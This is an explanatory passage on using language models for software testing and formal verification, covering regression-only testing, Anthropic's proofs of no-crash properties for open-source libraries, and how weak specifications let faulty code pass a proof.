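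Like other comparisons with an old version, these tests can't find a fault that the old version already had. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the field's focus on such comparisons the "Regression Only Trap", and argues for catching tests that also find faults in new features. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, so those tests need another source for the expected result.

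### Proof for every permitted input

All these methods try a finite number of inputs, whereas a formal proof can cover every input. Someone first writes a formal specification, which is a statement of what the program must do, precise enough for a computer to process. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a proof checker confirms each step.

Until recently this took too much expert work for most software. *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes work on a blockchain, where the main property to prove was that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. It puts the work of proving this at four person-weeks in July 2025, even though the proof covered only a simplified model of the system.

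Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, and the researchers turned what those tests check into formal specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and took a few weeks. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program finishes without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

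Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was in libexpat, a library for reading structured text, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its memory.

The guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V chips, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model in place of the real Linux. Most computers that run such libraries use other chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof for one complete Linux program on x86, which is much more widely used. Anthropic also released specifications for some tests that Claude couldn't prove, so the count of 239 successes doesn't give a success rate.

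The most important limit is what the specifications require. They check a library's answers only where somebody had written such a check into the fuzz test. A proof that the second-largest function never crashes on a list of two or more numbers would succeed, fault and all. Other formal specifications would do better or worse:

| Formal specification | Does the faulty function meet it? |
|---|---|
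| For any list of at least two numbers, the function doesn't crash | Yes |
| For any list of at least two numbers, the result is the second-to-last item after sorting | Yes, because the specification repeats the fault |
| For any list of at least two *different* numbers with no repeats, the result is the second largest | Yes, because the specification leaves out ties |
| For any list with at least two distinct values, the result is smaller than the largest | No, but a function that returns the smallest number does |
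| The same, and the result is in the list with no item between it and the largest | No, and only correct functions do |

A proof checker would accept valid proofs of the first three. A proof removes any doubt about untested inputs, but it only shows that the code meets the specification. If the customer wanted ties to count, even the last row is wrong.

Anthropic's project did include one specification of right answers. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data compression method, follows the published standard. Such a standard is a good source for a specification because it was written independently of the code, but most programs don't have one.

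Amrollahi and colleagues want benchmarks for programming models to require proofs. They wrote formal specifications for six faults in SWE-bench projects that the projects' own tests had missed. One was in a SymPy function that lists derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each rearrangement with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. If the list is already in order, the two are the same and the fault has no effect. But given `[1, 0]`, the function accepted `[1, 0]` as a derangement, although neither item had moved.

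The specification for that case requires every rearrangement the function accepts to be a derangement. It doesn't require the function to accept every derangement, so a function that rejected everything would also meet it. The researchers deliberately left this out because the one condition was enough to distinguish the faulty code from the corrected code. But they already knew the fault when they wrote the specification, and they picked the six cases from about twenty attempts. The examples show that a specification can express the missing requirement, but not whether anyone would have written it before the fault was discovered.

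The experiments on existing benchmarks used ready-made specifications, and the difficult part was the proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for 189 tasks, and 142 passed the tests. With up to 50 attempts to prove each program correct and up to 50 to refute it, the model proved 29 of those correct. It could neither prove nor refute the other 113, most of which were probably correct too. On a second collection, it proved only one of the 60 programs that passed. GPT-5.1 had similar results. Both models are now old, and Anthropic's project suggests that newer ones can prove far more.

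Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in deciding what to prove. They write on behalf of a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but the table above illustrates the same difficulty. A model that writes both the specification and the proof can make the same mistake in both. Amrollahi and colleagues propose that human experts check each specification for conditions that are too weak or that hold for any program. They consider this easier than reviewing a test suite, because a specification states in one place what the code should do, while a reader of a test suite has to infer it from examples.

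Writing a specification can also expose faults before anybody proves anything, because the writer has to decide cases such as `[5, 5]`. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 restate a software toolkit in a formal language, which led to 16 sets of corrections. They accept that the faults were real, but point out that finding them didn't show that the rest of the code was correct.
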